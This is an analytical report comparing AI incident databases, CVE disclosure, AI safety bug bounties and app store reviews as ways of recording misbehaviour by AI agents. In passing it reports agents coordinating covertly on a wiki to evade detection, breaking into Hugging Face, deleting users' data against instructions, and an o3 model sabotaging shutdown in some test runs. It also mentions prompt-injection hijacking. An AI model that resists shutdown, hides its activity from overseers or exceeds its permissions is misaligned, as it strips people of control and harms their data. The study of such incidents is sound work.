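The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board shows how the two methods differ. The agents began posting links there on 24 May 2026, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, and Fortune (2026) reported that the episode lasted about two months. The AI Incident Database covers it in a single entry, *Incident 1668*, with the correct date. The entry has two news stories and OpenAI's response attached, and its description includes the company's objection to the word "hacking".

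The OECD monitor has at least three entries for the same episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start of the episode to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date and combines the episode with the attack on Hugging Face.

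The model that wrote the summaries probably introduced the wrong years. Reuters reported that the agents had hijacked the site "this spring", and a model working from such a phrase has to supply the year itself. Even more likely, the extra entries appeared because the OECD's method adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The combined entry mentions an EU investigation, so it probably came from later coverage.

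The OECD monitor has three more entries for the Hugging Face intrusion: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July; *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), dated 28 July; and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August. The AI Incident Database has one entry, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor therefore has at least six entries for two episodes. A reader who relied on the years in the summaries would also conclude that OpenAI's agents began taking over wikis in 2023.

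These errors bias the monitor's count toward the most famous events, because a story that stays in the news for weeks has more chances to produce a duplicate than one that local papers cover for a day. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. Two entries for 1 December describe what seems to be the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them combines it with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

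The OECD now calls its AI incidents monitor an "automated media discourse monitor". The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor's data to study how coverage shifts among 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The data are better suited to studying coverage than to counting harms.

### Three collections of agent incidents

Three newer collections concentrate on agents, and each selects its cases differently.

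The smallest and most closely examined incident database is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior.

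Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested its models. Nearly half the list depends on one company's willingness to publish, and the list cannot show whether Anthropic's agents misbehave more than others. No case came from an outside reporter such as a bystander or a customer.

METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have caught or stopped the conduct. A grader running on Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each case within its tier. Seven of the cases came from that model's system card, so a person should probably check at least those scores.

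METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 cases. In none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, a case in which an agent had successfully erased the evidence would have been much less likely to be found. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

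Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports by users. The project collects public posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and a language model sorts them into 14 categories of misbehavior. The published set excludes posts from X and any label with a model confidence below 0.9. Because the model is given only the post, its confidence in a label does not measure how likely the event is to have happened.

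Most of the reported harm was small:

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43.4% of the reports, while only 6% are labeled "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The project describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events", but the alarming title makes this warning easy to miss. Still, the collection includes ordinary annoyances that journalists ignore, and nearly four fifths of the reports would probably never have made the news.

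Enkrypt AI describes its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) as "verified". Each record requires a source that Enkrypt AI's staff have retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. Rule-based software classifies the record, and a curator reviews it and gives a written reason for any change. These checks confirm that the source contains the claim, but not that the claim is true. The company also sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about agents.

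The registry separates researchers' demonstrations from actual losses, which other lists often mix. It marks a record as realised harm only if an agent caused real consequences for a real party. Enkrypt AI also warns against using the registry to rank companies, because "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

### What a listing proves

An entry in an incident database proves that somebody published an account and that an editor or a program judged it to fit the database's definition of an incident. The entry alone doesn't establish that the reported loss happened, that an agent caused it, whose agent it was or what its instructions were. An attached source may establish all of these, particularly if the company admits them, though some newspaper stories behind such entries have been hoaxes. Anyone relying on an entry should read its sources first.

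A missing entry proves even less. Atherton and McGregor expect the databases to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. The number of reports attached to an entry mostly measures press interest. The entry on a spying campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state allegedly used Claude Code has 34 reports, while the entry on a man who said that an Anthropic agent had deleted 15 years of family photos has one.

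The editors' own interests also affect which incidents are recorded. After stories about manipulated election videos in Kosovo caught his attention, Atherton searched back through the local press, and about 15 of the 148 new entries concern that country. He warns readers not to take this as a measure of frequency. His search did preserve incidents that the international press had overlooked.

Comparing companies by their database entries can make one that discloses its own incidents look worse than one that does not. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the database now has three entries for that disclosure, each with 16 reports attached. A developer that found three similar intrusions and stayed silent would have none.

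Totals from different collections are not comparable because the collections count different things. METR counts acts by agents, Reward Hacking in the Wild counts posts, and the OECD monitor counts groups of news articles, including forecasts. None of them includes the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, so none can be used to calculate a rate of misbehavior.

The collections also draw on each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database. Enkrypt AI looks for leads in incident databases, and Reward Hacking in the Wild collects the AI Incident Database's records without republishing them. Even if all of them listed PocketOS's loss of its database, the only witness would still be the company's founder.

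### Who decides, and what happens to a false entry

| Collection | Who can report | What counts as support | Who decides | What happens to a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, including anonymously | A published account | Two editors | Editors revise, reclassify or remove it after contrary reporting |
| OECD monitor | News outlets, through their coverage | News articles | Language models | The published method includes no correction step |
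| METR's list | METR and the companies it assesses | Transcripts, company documents and private company accounts | METR, with AI help in searching and grading | No stated procedure |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Anyone who posts on the sites it searches | The user's own post | A language model | People it quotes can ask for removal |
| Agent Incident Registry | Anyone with a source and a reply address | A retrieved source and an exact quotation | Software, then a curator | Staff quarantine what they cannot verify, with no stated procedure for a claim later disproved |

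None of these collections requires anyone to hear from the accused company before publishing an entry. A journalist may have asked the company for comment, but a user posting on GitHub doesn't have to. The AI Incident Database comes closest to giving the company a hearing, since it can attach a response afterwards, as it did with OpenAI's.

Researchers can download the whole AI Incident Database, but their copies don't update when editors remove a false entry. A researcher using an old copy could therefore keep counting an incident that the editors had withdrawn. Atherton and McGregor advise checking the live site before relying on anything important in a copy.

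## Vulnerability disclosure and the reproducible flaw

Software security developed its way of handling reports from strangers before the incident databases did. The reporter describes a flaw precisely enough for the recipient to reproduce it, and the recipient tries. If the attempt succeeds, the reporter's identity and credentials hardly matter.

Checking a report by reproducing the problem works better for flaws than for incidents. It also works better for ordinary programs than for AI agents, because an agent can delete a folder on one run and behave well on the next fifty.

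### How a flaw gets its number

Say a researcher discovers that a program lets strangers read private files. The report usually goes through five steps:

1. The researcher privately tells the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the program.
2. The vendor tries to reproduce the flaw and decides whether it is a security problem.
3. An authorised numbering body reserves an identifier for it, such as CVE-2023-52071.
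4. The vendor works on a fix while the researcher stays silent until an agreed date. Many researchers allow 90 days.
5. The vendor or the researcher publishes the details, and the numbering body adds a record to a public catalogue.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, and the US government's cybersecurity agency oversees it. More than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A CVE number gives a flaw a shared name but does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is.

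Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CNA should issue a CVE number if it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, it covers the product, and the flaw is public or soon will be. The rules leave the timing of disclosure to the people involved, but they require a CNA to publish its record within 72 hours of making a CVE number public.

The rules do not require the numbering body to reproduce the flaw. If it cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should issue a number anyway, so that people have a shared name for what they are disputing. Reproduction often matters later, when others try to use the record. Under the first dispute policy (CVE Program, 2022), anyone could dispute a record that lacked the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. A second version replaced that policy in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

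Vendors want that detail from the start. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Stig Palmquist spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers and asked for short reports with the minimum needed to understand and reproduce the issue. A working demonstration, a test or a proposed fix also helps. Maintainers had particular reason to want short reports because long machine-written ones were taking up much of their time.

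A published record can later be labelled "rejected" or "disputed". The numbering body withdraws a rejected record, perhaps because it duplicated another or because there was no vulnerability. A disputed record stays in the catalogue with a note explaining the disagreement. The numbering body must give its reasons in both cases.

### When the vendor issues the numbers

Many of the organizations that assign identification numbers to software flaws are vendors, and they get the first chance to number flaws in their own products. They know the code best, but each number they assign is also a public admission of a flaw, and customers and competitors can count these admissions.

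The rules partly correct for this by giving a vendor's admission more weight than its denial. If a vendor accepts that a flaw exists, other numbering bodies should agree, but if it denies the flaw, the reporter can appeal. This makes sense because a vendor harms its own interests by admitting a flaw, as Replit did, but not by denying one.

If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to issue a number or ignores the request for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide instead and, if it finds a vulnerability, have someone else issue the number. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies it, the reporter has to open a dispute.

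The time limits are looser than they look. The CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, explained in its January minutes that the 72-hour expectation for issuing a number starts only once someone has determined that there is a vulnerability. The board was discussing a case in which a vendor did not consider a researcher's finding a vulnerability. A second numbering body took up the researcher's complaint and eventually published the record itself. The researcher had an organisation to argue the case, but a lone user might not have one.

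A dispute over curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had the opposite outcome. Its lead developer recounts in *a CVE dispute* that curl could, under a rare combination of conditions, accept a website's security certificate when it should have rejected it. The maintainers fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE number, because an attacker would already have needed privileged access nearby. The reporter appealed in February 2026. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and got much the same answer each time. On 24 June it agreed with them.

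This is one party's account, though it quotes MITRE's decision. Everyone in the dispute agreed that the bug existed, because it had been reproduced. They spent the four months arguing about whether it mattered. The developer argued against assigning a CVE number because curl runs in about thirty billion places, so each number creates work for security teams around the world. This concern is reasonable, but a vendor with something to hide could make the same argument.

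MITRE also acts as a numbering body of last resort. It takes requests from the public and can issue a number over a vendor's refusal after a valid dispute, though the request waits in the same queue as the others. Since August 2026, a vendor must offer a way to request a number without terms that restrict publication of the record, or it loses its right to the first chance to issue one. This rule discourages vendors from accepting reports only from people who have promised not to disclose the flaw.

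### Flaws without an attacker

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, harming "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, easily fits this definition.

Lemkin's loss fits the definition of a vulnerability much less well. The Replit agent damaged the integrity and availability of his data, but nobody attacked him. The definition also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, and an instruction to leave the code alone might count as such a policy. A numbering body could reasonably accept or reject the case as a vulnerability.

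NVIDIA, which publishes AI models, argues that CVE numbers are for discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that these lie in the applications around a model rather than in the model. This view suits NVIDIA's interests, but a CVE working group similarly found that most problems arise in applications of AI models, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). On that view, Replit's failure to separate test data from live data could get a number, but the model's tendency to run destructive commands probably could not, even though it might cause the same loss in another company's product.

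The CVE rules forbid a numbering body to refuse a number solely because the technology is AI. OpenAI, which numbers flaws in its own products, nonetheless excludes model behaviour. It also generally issues no numbers for problems on its own servers, where much of a hosted agent runs, even though the CVE catalogue has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. An outsider could therefore find a security flaw in one of OpenAI's hosted agents, see it fixed, and still have no public record of it.

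Some of the excluded reports now have somewhere else to go. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's older bounty for security flaws had rewarded 409 of them since April 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The new programme covers three kinds of misconduct by OpenAI's agents:

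| Reported conduct | What the report needs |
|---|---|
| Text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's agent | The attack must work at least 50% of the time |
| An agent does something disallowed on OpenAI's own website | It must happen at scale |
| An agent takes some other potentially harmful action | Plausible and material harm |

The programme excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules on content. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations.

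A 50% reproducibility threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is high for hijackings. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 1,000 people and succeeds 2% of the time hijacks 20 agents. The threshold does not apply to other harmful actions, so a report of a rare but destructive mistake could qualify.

The volunteer administrator of a wiki full of agents' text would fall under the last row of the table. The administrator can show material harm, but researchers have to apply to take part, and the administrator has never seen the task or the prompt, so cannot tell OpenAI how to reproduce the behavior.

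### What a failed test proves

Many flaws in ordinary software appear every time the conditions are right, though some are intermittent. Agents behave less consistently, so weighing a failed attempt to reproduce their misbehavior requires calculating how likely the attempt was to fail even if the report is accurate.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs do not influence each other. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of seeing the misbehavior at least once is therefore

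1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, a tester who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of seeing the misbehavior at least once. The other 36% of the time, the tester sees nothing wrong even though the report is true.

| Share of runs with misbehavior | Chance that 10 runs are all clean | Chance that 50 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
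|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero | 5 |
| 7% | 48% | 2.7% | 42 |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

The 7% row matches a real experimental result. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 7 of 100 runs despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. If that is the true rate, someone who checked the result with ten runs would have a nearly even chance of seeing no sabotage.

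A clean test is still some evidence against a report. If the agent never misbehaves, 50 runs are certain to be clean, and if it misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that all 50 will be. Fifty clean runs therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of about 2.7. They are much stronger evidence against a frequent problem, because an agent that misbehaved in 6% of runs would produce 50 clean runs less than 5% of the time. A test of this size can refute a claim that the agent always misbehaves, but it is only weak evidence against a report that it did so once.

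The formula also holds only if the tester has recreated the right conditions. The developer whose files Claude Code deleted had 614 folders that were pointers to his originals. A tester who used ordinary folders could run the job 3,000 times without deleting an original, because this accident could not happen in that setup. A test can also miss the flaw if the model's developer has updated the model since the report. Anyone can still download an old version of curl, but the public may have no access to last month's version of a hosted agent.

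A single run that reproduces the misbehavior is far more informative than a single run that does not, because it proves that the agent can behave this way. It does not prove that the agent did so to the reporter, and it is little evidence of how often the behavior occurs.

The label "could not reproduce" therefore means little without the number of runs, the model version and the conditions. "No deletion in 50 runs on the current version, using ordinary folders" is useful because another reader can work out what the test would have missed, and the original reporter can point out that the folders were wrong. A recipient who closes the case as false has gone beyond the evidence. It would be better to leave the case open, especially as a second report from an unconnected user could justify doing the other 99 runs.

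### The Misalignment Bounty

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tried to make reproducibility part of the report itself. Its Misalignment Bounty, which ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025, offered prizes for clear examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals.

Each entrant had to submit a prompt, a description and a container, a packaged computing environment with all the files the agent would need. The organisers used the prompt to run an agent based on o3 in that environment. A language model then checked the logs for genuine misalignment, and people made the final decision. The organisers did not need to know or trust the entrant because they could watch the run themselves.

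They received 295 submissions and gave prizes to nine, or about 3%. One entry won $1,000, three won $500 and five won $250.

It would be wrong to conclude that 97% of the reports were false. Turtayev and colleagues do not break down why the other 286 failed, and their eight criteria allow for many reasons:

- **Truth and realism:** the scenario had to fit current or near-future AI abilities, assume nothing impossible, and arise without contrived prompts.
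- **Seriousness:** it had to involve real harm or an ethical violation, and a threat that non-experts could grasp.
- **Appeal:** it had to be new, explainable in two or three sentences, and likely to spread widely, which the organisers called "viral potential".

An entrant could therefore send a true, repeatable and harmful example and lose because it was dull or somebody had already published a similar one. Those rules are fair for a contest meant to raise public awareness, but a safety team that applied them to incoming reports would discard many that it needed.

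Chance may also have eliminated some entries. The paper does not give the number of times the organisers ran each one. If they ran each only once, an entry that worked 7% of the time would have had a 93% chance of failing.

The nine winning entries also have limits. Entrants could keep adjusting a scenario until the agent misbehaved. The organisers flagged suggestive wording in the winning prompts but did not test how different wording changed the results. Turtayev and colleagues distinguish this deliberate provocation from finding unprompted misbehavior in ordinary use. A container can prove that an agent will do something in a setting built for the purpose, but not how often this happens to real customers. The organisers published the submissions, so anyone who doubts a result or a refusal can run it again.

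### A standard report for AI flaws

Most people with a complaint about an agent cannot build a container to reproduce the problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a three-part system that requires less from reporters and covers more kinds of flaws.

The first is a standard form for reporting AI flaws, which records the system, its version and the behaviour, and helps the recipient reproduce the flaw. A company could then compare reports from different people and sort them faster. For agents, the form would be most useful if it also included the number of attempts and how often the agent misbehaved. A tester who knows that it misbehaved in three of 40 attempts can estimate roughly how long to keep trying.

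The second part is legal protection for researchers, because testing an agent for misbehavior can break the company's terms of service, and reporting the result reveals the breach. Longpre and co-authors want companies to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and to promise good-faith researchers a safe harbour from legal action. GovAI's proposed safe harbours would complement this by protecting companies that report their own incidents.

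The third is a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it affects. The same weakness can exist in several companies' models, so a report sent to only one of them does not protect the others' customers.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports about agents that the CVE system would probably refuse, but only about OpenAI's products and within limits the company sets. The CVE Program's draft guidance on AI was meant to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should receive a CVE number. Neither provides a shared place to report agents' behaviour.

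In its largest recent change, the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority in 2026 to number flaws that their models find in other people's software. Under the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for an initial six months, the companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and notify the vendor before publishing anything of medium or high severity. They may not number flaws in the products of a vendor that is itself a CNA. These conditions are sensible, and they show how much an outsider needs to be believed about ordinary software. Someone reporting on one of these companies' agents would struggle to meet these conditions, largely because the company has the model version and the logs.

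### Who decides, and what happens to a false report

| Channel | Who can report | What counts as support | Who decides | What happens to a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Anyone | Reasonable evidence, ideally a way to reproduce the flaw | Usually the vendor, if it is a numbering body, with appeal to a supervising body | The numbering body refuses it, rejects the record or marks it as disputed |
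| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | A hijacking that works at least half the time, or plausible and material harm | OpenAI's bounty teams | No stated procedure |
| Misalignment Bounty | Anyone who could package an example | A run that the organisers could watch | A language model, then the organisers | No prize, but the submission stays public |

Few CVE records are rejected after publication. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted 40,480 records with a 2025 number. Numbering bodies had rejected 1,545 before publication, 85 after it, and another 18 after a dispute. In January 2026, 120 records carried the "disputed" tag.

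These figures could mean that nearly all published records are sound. Beardsley also suggests that disputing a record may be so tedious that most people do not bother. The counts are consistent with either explanation, and a system that issues a number when in doubt will inevitably publish some mistakes.

A mistaken vulnerability record can be hard to remove even when the vendor objects at once. In December 2023 an anonymous person obtained a CVE number from MITRE for a supposed flaw in curl, and the record became public the following month. Curl's maintainers did not consider the flaw a security problem and asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE at first preferred to mark it as disputed, partly because the reporter might appeal, and rejected it only in February. In the meantime, companies that run vulnerability databases were asking the maintainers whether they should warn their users.

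Members of the CVE Board disagreed in October 2025 about how to handle records that stay disputed indefinitely. Some wanted a panel with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others preferred to leave both sides' arguments on the record and let users judge by their own circumstances. A panel should usually be able to settle a dispute about software that anyone can download and test. But if an agent misbehaved in 2% of runs, on a version its developer has since replaced, it may no longer be possible to test the report, and "disputed" would be the accurate label.

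## App store reviews, fake reviews and brigading

A company that receives a vulnerability report usually tries to reproduce the flaw. App stores rely on numbers instead, and neither Apple nor Google describes having staff reproduce the problems reviewers report.

One review is weak evidence, because its writer may be mistaken or lying. But suppose 40 people write in the same week that an AI assistant has emailed their contacts without asking since the latest update. They are unlikely to have all made the same mistake independently. If they are connected, for example because they all read one angry post or somebody paid them, their agreement is poor evidence about the assistant.

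### How Apple and Google handle reviews

Only people who have downloaded an app through the App Store can review it there, and Apple's *About Ratings and Reviews* says the company confirms the download before publishing a review. Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* says people can review anything they have bought or rented from Google Play. Each user can rate an app once and change the rating later. A download doesn't prove that the reviewer used the app, much less that the app did what the review describes.

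Both stores show an average rating from one to five stars, but they calculate it differently. Apple keeps a separate average for each country or region, and a developer can reset it when releasing a new version, according to Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses*. The written reviews stay, and the app's page shows a notice of the reset until enough people have rated the new version. Google Play gives more weight to recent ratings rather than restarting the average, according to Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*. Both methods are fair to an app that has improved, but under either one, an assistant that deleted files in March could have an excellent rating by December.

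Both stores also publish machine-written summaries of an app's reviews. Google produces one only if enough reviews share a theme, so a rare but serious failure is unlikely to appear in it.

Developers cannot delete a review. They can post one public reply. The store then notifies the reviewer, who may revise the review. A developer who thinks a review breaks the rules can report it to the store, which decides whether to remove it. Apple does not tell the reviewer that the developer reported the review.

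Fake and paid reviews break both stores' rules. Google also forbids reviewing from several accounts, reviewing an employer's product, and posting political or social commentary unrelated to the app.

In 2025 Apple processed more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews and blocked nearly 195 million as fraudulent, or about 15%, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). For 2024, Apple (2025) reported blocking 143 million of 1.2 billion, or about 12%. The increase could mean more fraud, better detection or a stricter filter. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in 2025, both inflated and deflated.

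Neither company's figures include an error rate. If Apple's filter wrongly blocked 1% of genuine reviews, it would suppress about 11 million a year.

### What reviews of AI apps contain

Most app reviews are too short to describe an incident. For *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) collected reviews of six AI apps, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. About 66% of the English reviews had fewer than ten words. They discarded those and used software to sort the remaining 17,012 by topic and tone. The most negative topics were ordinary app problems. Reviews were negative in 91% of cases about advertising, 89% about signing in, 83% about server failures and 73% about subscriptions.

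None of the 20 largest topics concerned an assistant acting without permission, but the analysis may have missed some complaints about this. The software needed at least 30 similar reviews to form a topic, so 20 reviews describing the same deleted files would not have formed one. It also left 27% of the reviews unsorted.

Searching reviews for one specific harm works better. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. They started with 154,315 Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. People read all the flagged reviews and rejected 240, or 23%.

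Of the 800 remaining complaints, 177 described behaviour that continued after the user objected. Another 85 described a failure of safeguards, such as the chatbot ignoring a command to stop. This many similar complaints were a good reason to investigate the company, but they cannot show what share of users had the experience. The search probably also missed some complaints, because nobody read the reviews that the model had not selected, apart from a test sample of 500. The team had also excluded long reviews to save money, although these may have been the most detailed.

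For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues searched three million reviews of 90 apps for reports of hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical output. A keyword filter left about 20,000 reviews. Two researchers read 1,000 of these and confirmed that 350 described hallucinations. The paper's rate of 1.75% is unsound because it divides 350 by 20,000, as if none of the 19,000 unread reviews described a hallucination.

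The choice of store can also change the result. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) compared reviews of 59 apps available on both Apple's and Google's stores, and found that complaints about gender and ethnic bias were common enough to form a separate topic in Apple's reviews but not in Google's. Researchers also seldom know whether the reviews are real. *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (2026), a survey of this research, lists checking whether reviews are authentic as future work.

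These studies mostly concern what chatbots wrote, and an agent's actions are harder to judge from a review. "It deleted my photos" could describe an agent's mistake, a synchronisation setting or the user's own error. Google gives developers the app version and device type for some reviews, which may help them find the cause, but the app version does not identify the model that was running on the company's servers that day. Everyone else has only the text and star rating.

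Bystanders can't effectively report an AI agent's misbehavior through app store reviews. The administrator of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with text could have downloaded ChatGPT and left a one-star review, but Google wants reviews to reflect the writer's experience with the app. The car rental firms that lost service when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would not have known which app to review.

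### Bought reviews

A fake review describes an experience its writer did not have. Companies usually buy fake reviews to praise their own products, which can hide true complaints.

In August 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and six states sued Roomster, an app for finding rooms and flatmates. The FTC alleged that the company had put tens of thousands of fake four- and five-star reviews in the app stores, while real customers were warning that many of the listings were fake. Roomster bought more than 20,000 reviews from one seller, according to the complaint as summarised in Kelley Drye's *FTC and Six States Announce Settlement Over Fake Reviews and Claims*.

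Buying fake reviews on this scale can make an app's average rating useless. If an app's only ratings were one star from each of 500 customers, adding 20,000 fake five-star ratings would raise its average from 1.0 to 4.9.

Investigators and stores look for four main signs of fake reviews: a sudden burst, newly created accounts, shared wording, and groups of accounts that have reviewed the same unrelated apps. Buyers of fake reviews know these signs. One of Roomster's owners asked the seller to keep the reviews "constant and random", and the trade publication Multifamily Dive reported that the executives also wanted them to come from different countries. A store that looked only for bursts could have missed these reviews. The FTC had emails between the company and the seller, which were better evidence than any pattern in the reviews.

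The settlement permanently banned Roomster and its owners from buying reviews. It included $47.1 million in judgments and penalties, but the FTC agreed to suspend these once the defendants had paid $1.6 million, because they could not afford the rest.

A US rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits fake reviews and reviews that conceal a connection to the company. The FTC can go straight to federal court to enforce it, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains. The law firm KJK (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, so if a court counted each of 20,000 reviews as a violation, the maximum would exceed $1 billion. The deterrent is mostly theoretical so far. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's first public step under the rule was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, and KJK notes that the letters are not findings of liability.

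### Real people acting together

In brigading, many people or accounts coordinate their reports or ratings to force an outcome. The participants are often real people with sincere opinions, so checking that each account belongs to a person does not solve the problem.

In the summer of 2020, TikTok users targeted the official app of Donald Trump's re-election campaign. Fortune (2020) counted more than 103,000 one-star reviews, which left the app with an average rating of 1.2. That average mostly measured hostility to the campaign and was of little use to a supporter who wanted to know whether the app worked. Reviewers had to download the app first, but this did not stop the TikTok users, and their extra downloads pushed the app up the store's rankings.

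A ratings campaign can provoke an opposing one. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, studied the video game *The Last of Us Part II* and found that a wave of ideologically motivated low ratings led other users to post high ones to offset it. The two waves may cancel out, but the average still doesn't show how good the game is. Cantone et al. also argue that misinformation alone does not explain such episodes, since people can agree on the facts and disagree about values.

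A surge of bad reviews doesn't prove that anyone organised it. QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to stop using ChatGPT, gained momentum after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War (also known as the Department of Defense). Its organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, for instance by cancelling a subscription or sharing a boycott message, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that one-star reviews of ChatGPT on Apple's store rose by 775% on Saturday 28 February 2026, then doubled on Sunday.

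There is no clear evidence that QuitGPT asked its supporters to leave one-star reviews. The reviews may have been spontaneous and sincere, since many people could have had the same idea after reading the same news. Even so, someone using one-star reviews to detect misbehavior by ChatGPT would have had a false alarm that weekend.

### True complaints that look like a campaign

Suppose an update causes an assistant to delete calendar entries, and 2,000 people give it one star within two days. The complaints are true, but they could trigger some of the same warnings as a coordinated review campaign.

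| Signal | In a campaign | After a bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A burst that follows a post or a news story | A burst that follows the update |
| Account age | Often many new accounts | Mostly established users, unless the app has just become popular |
| Shared wording | Phrases from a common script | The same error message or missing feature |
| Overlap between accounts | The same accounts have rated the same unrelated apps | Little overlap beyond popular apps |

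A real calendar fault can prompt many users to post similar complaints at once, so timing and wording are weak evidence of a campaign. Overlap in the apps the accounts have reviewed is better evidence, because the fault wouldn't explain why 2,000 strangers all reviewed the same obscure torch app last month.

The best test is to compare the complaints with the update's release. Developers often release an update to some users before others. If the assistant is at fault, complaints should come mainly from people who have the new version and become rarer after a fix. Participants in a campaign would have no reason to follow that pattern. This test fails when the company changes the model on its servers without updating the app, because then only the company's own records can show who received the change.

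Google normally holds new ratings and reviews for about 24 hours before publishing them. If its systems detect suspicious activity, it holds all new ratings and reviews for that app while it investigates. This is a sensible defence against a campaign, but if complaints about a bad update triggered it, it would hide true warnings while more people installed the faulty version. The developer can read the held reviews immediately, so they would still learn of the fault and could fix it. A store could reduce the harm by showing a notice that it had received an unusual number of complaints and was checking them.

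Metacritic, a website that collects ratings of games and films, stops users from reviewing a game for the first 48 hours after release, according to Coronado-Blázquez (2024) in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*. The delay gives people time to play the game before they judge it. A similar delay on reports about an AI agent would be dangerous if the agent could delete files on its first day. Coronado-Blázquez also found that deciding which reviews belonged to a campaign was still largely manual and subjective.

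Google estimates that in 2025 its defences prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted by review campaigns. This is a large effect, since an app with 10,000 ratings averaging 4.5 would need about 1,667 additional one-star ratings to fall to 4.0. Google does not disclose how often it mistook a wave of genuine reviews for a campaign, so nobody outside the company can tell how many deserved drops it also prevented.

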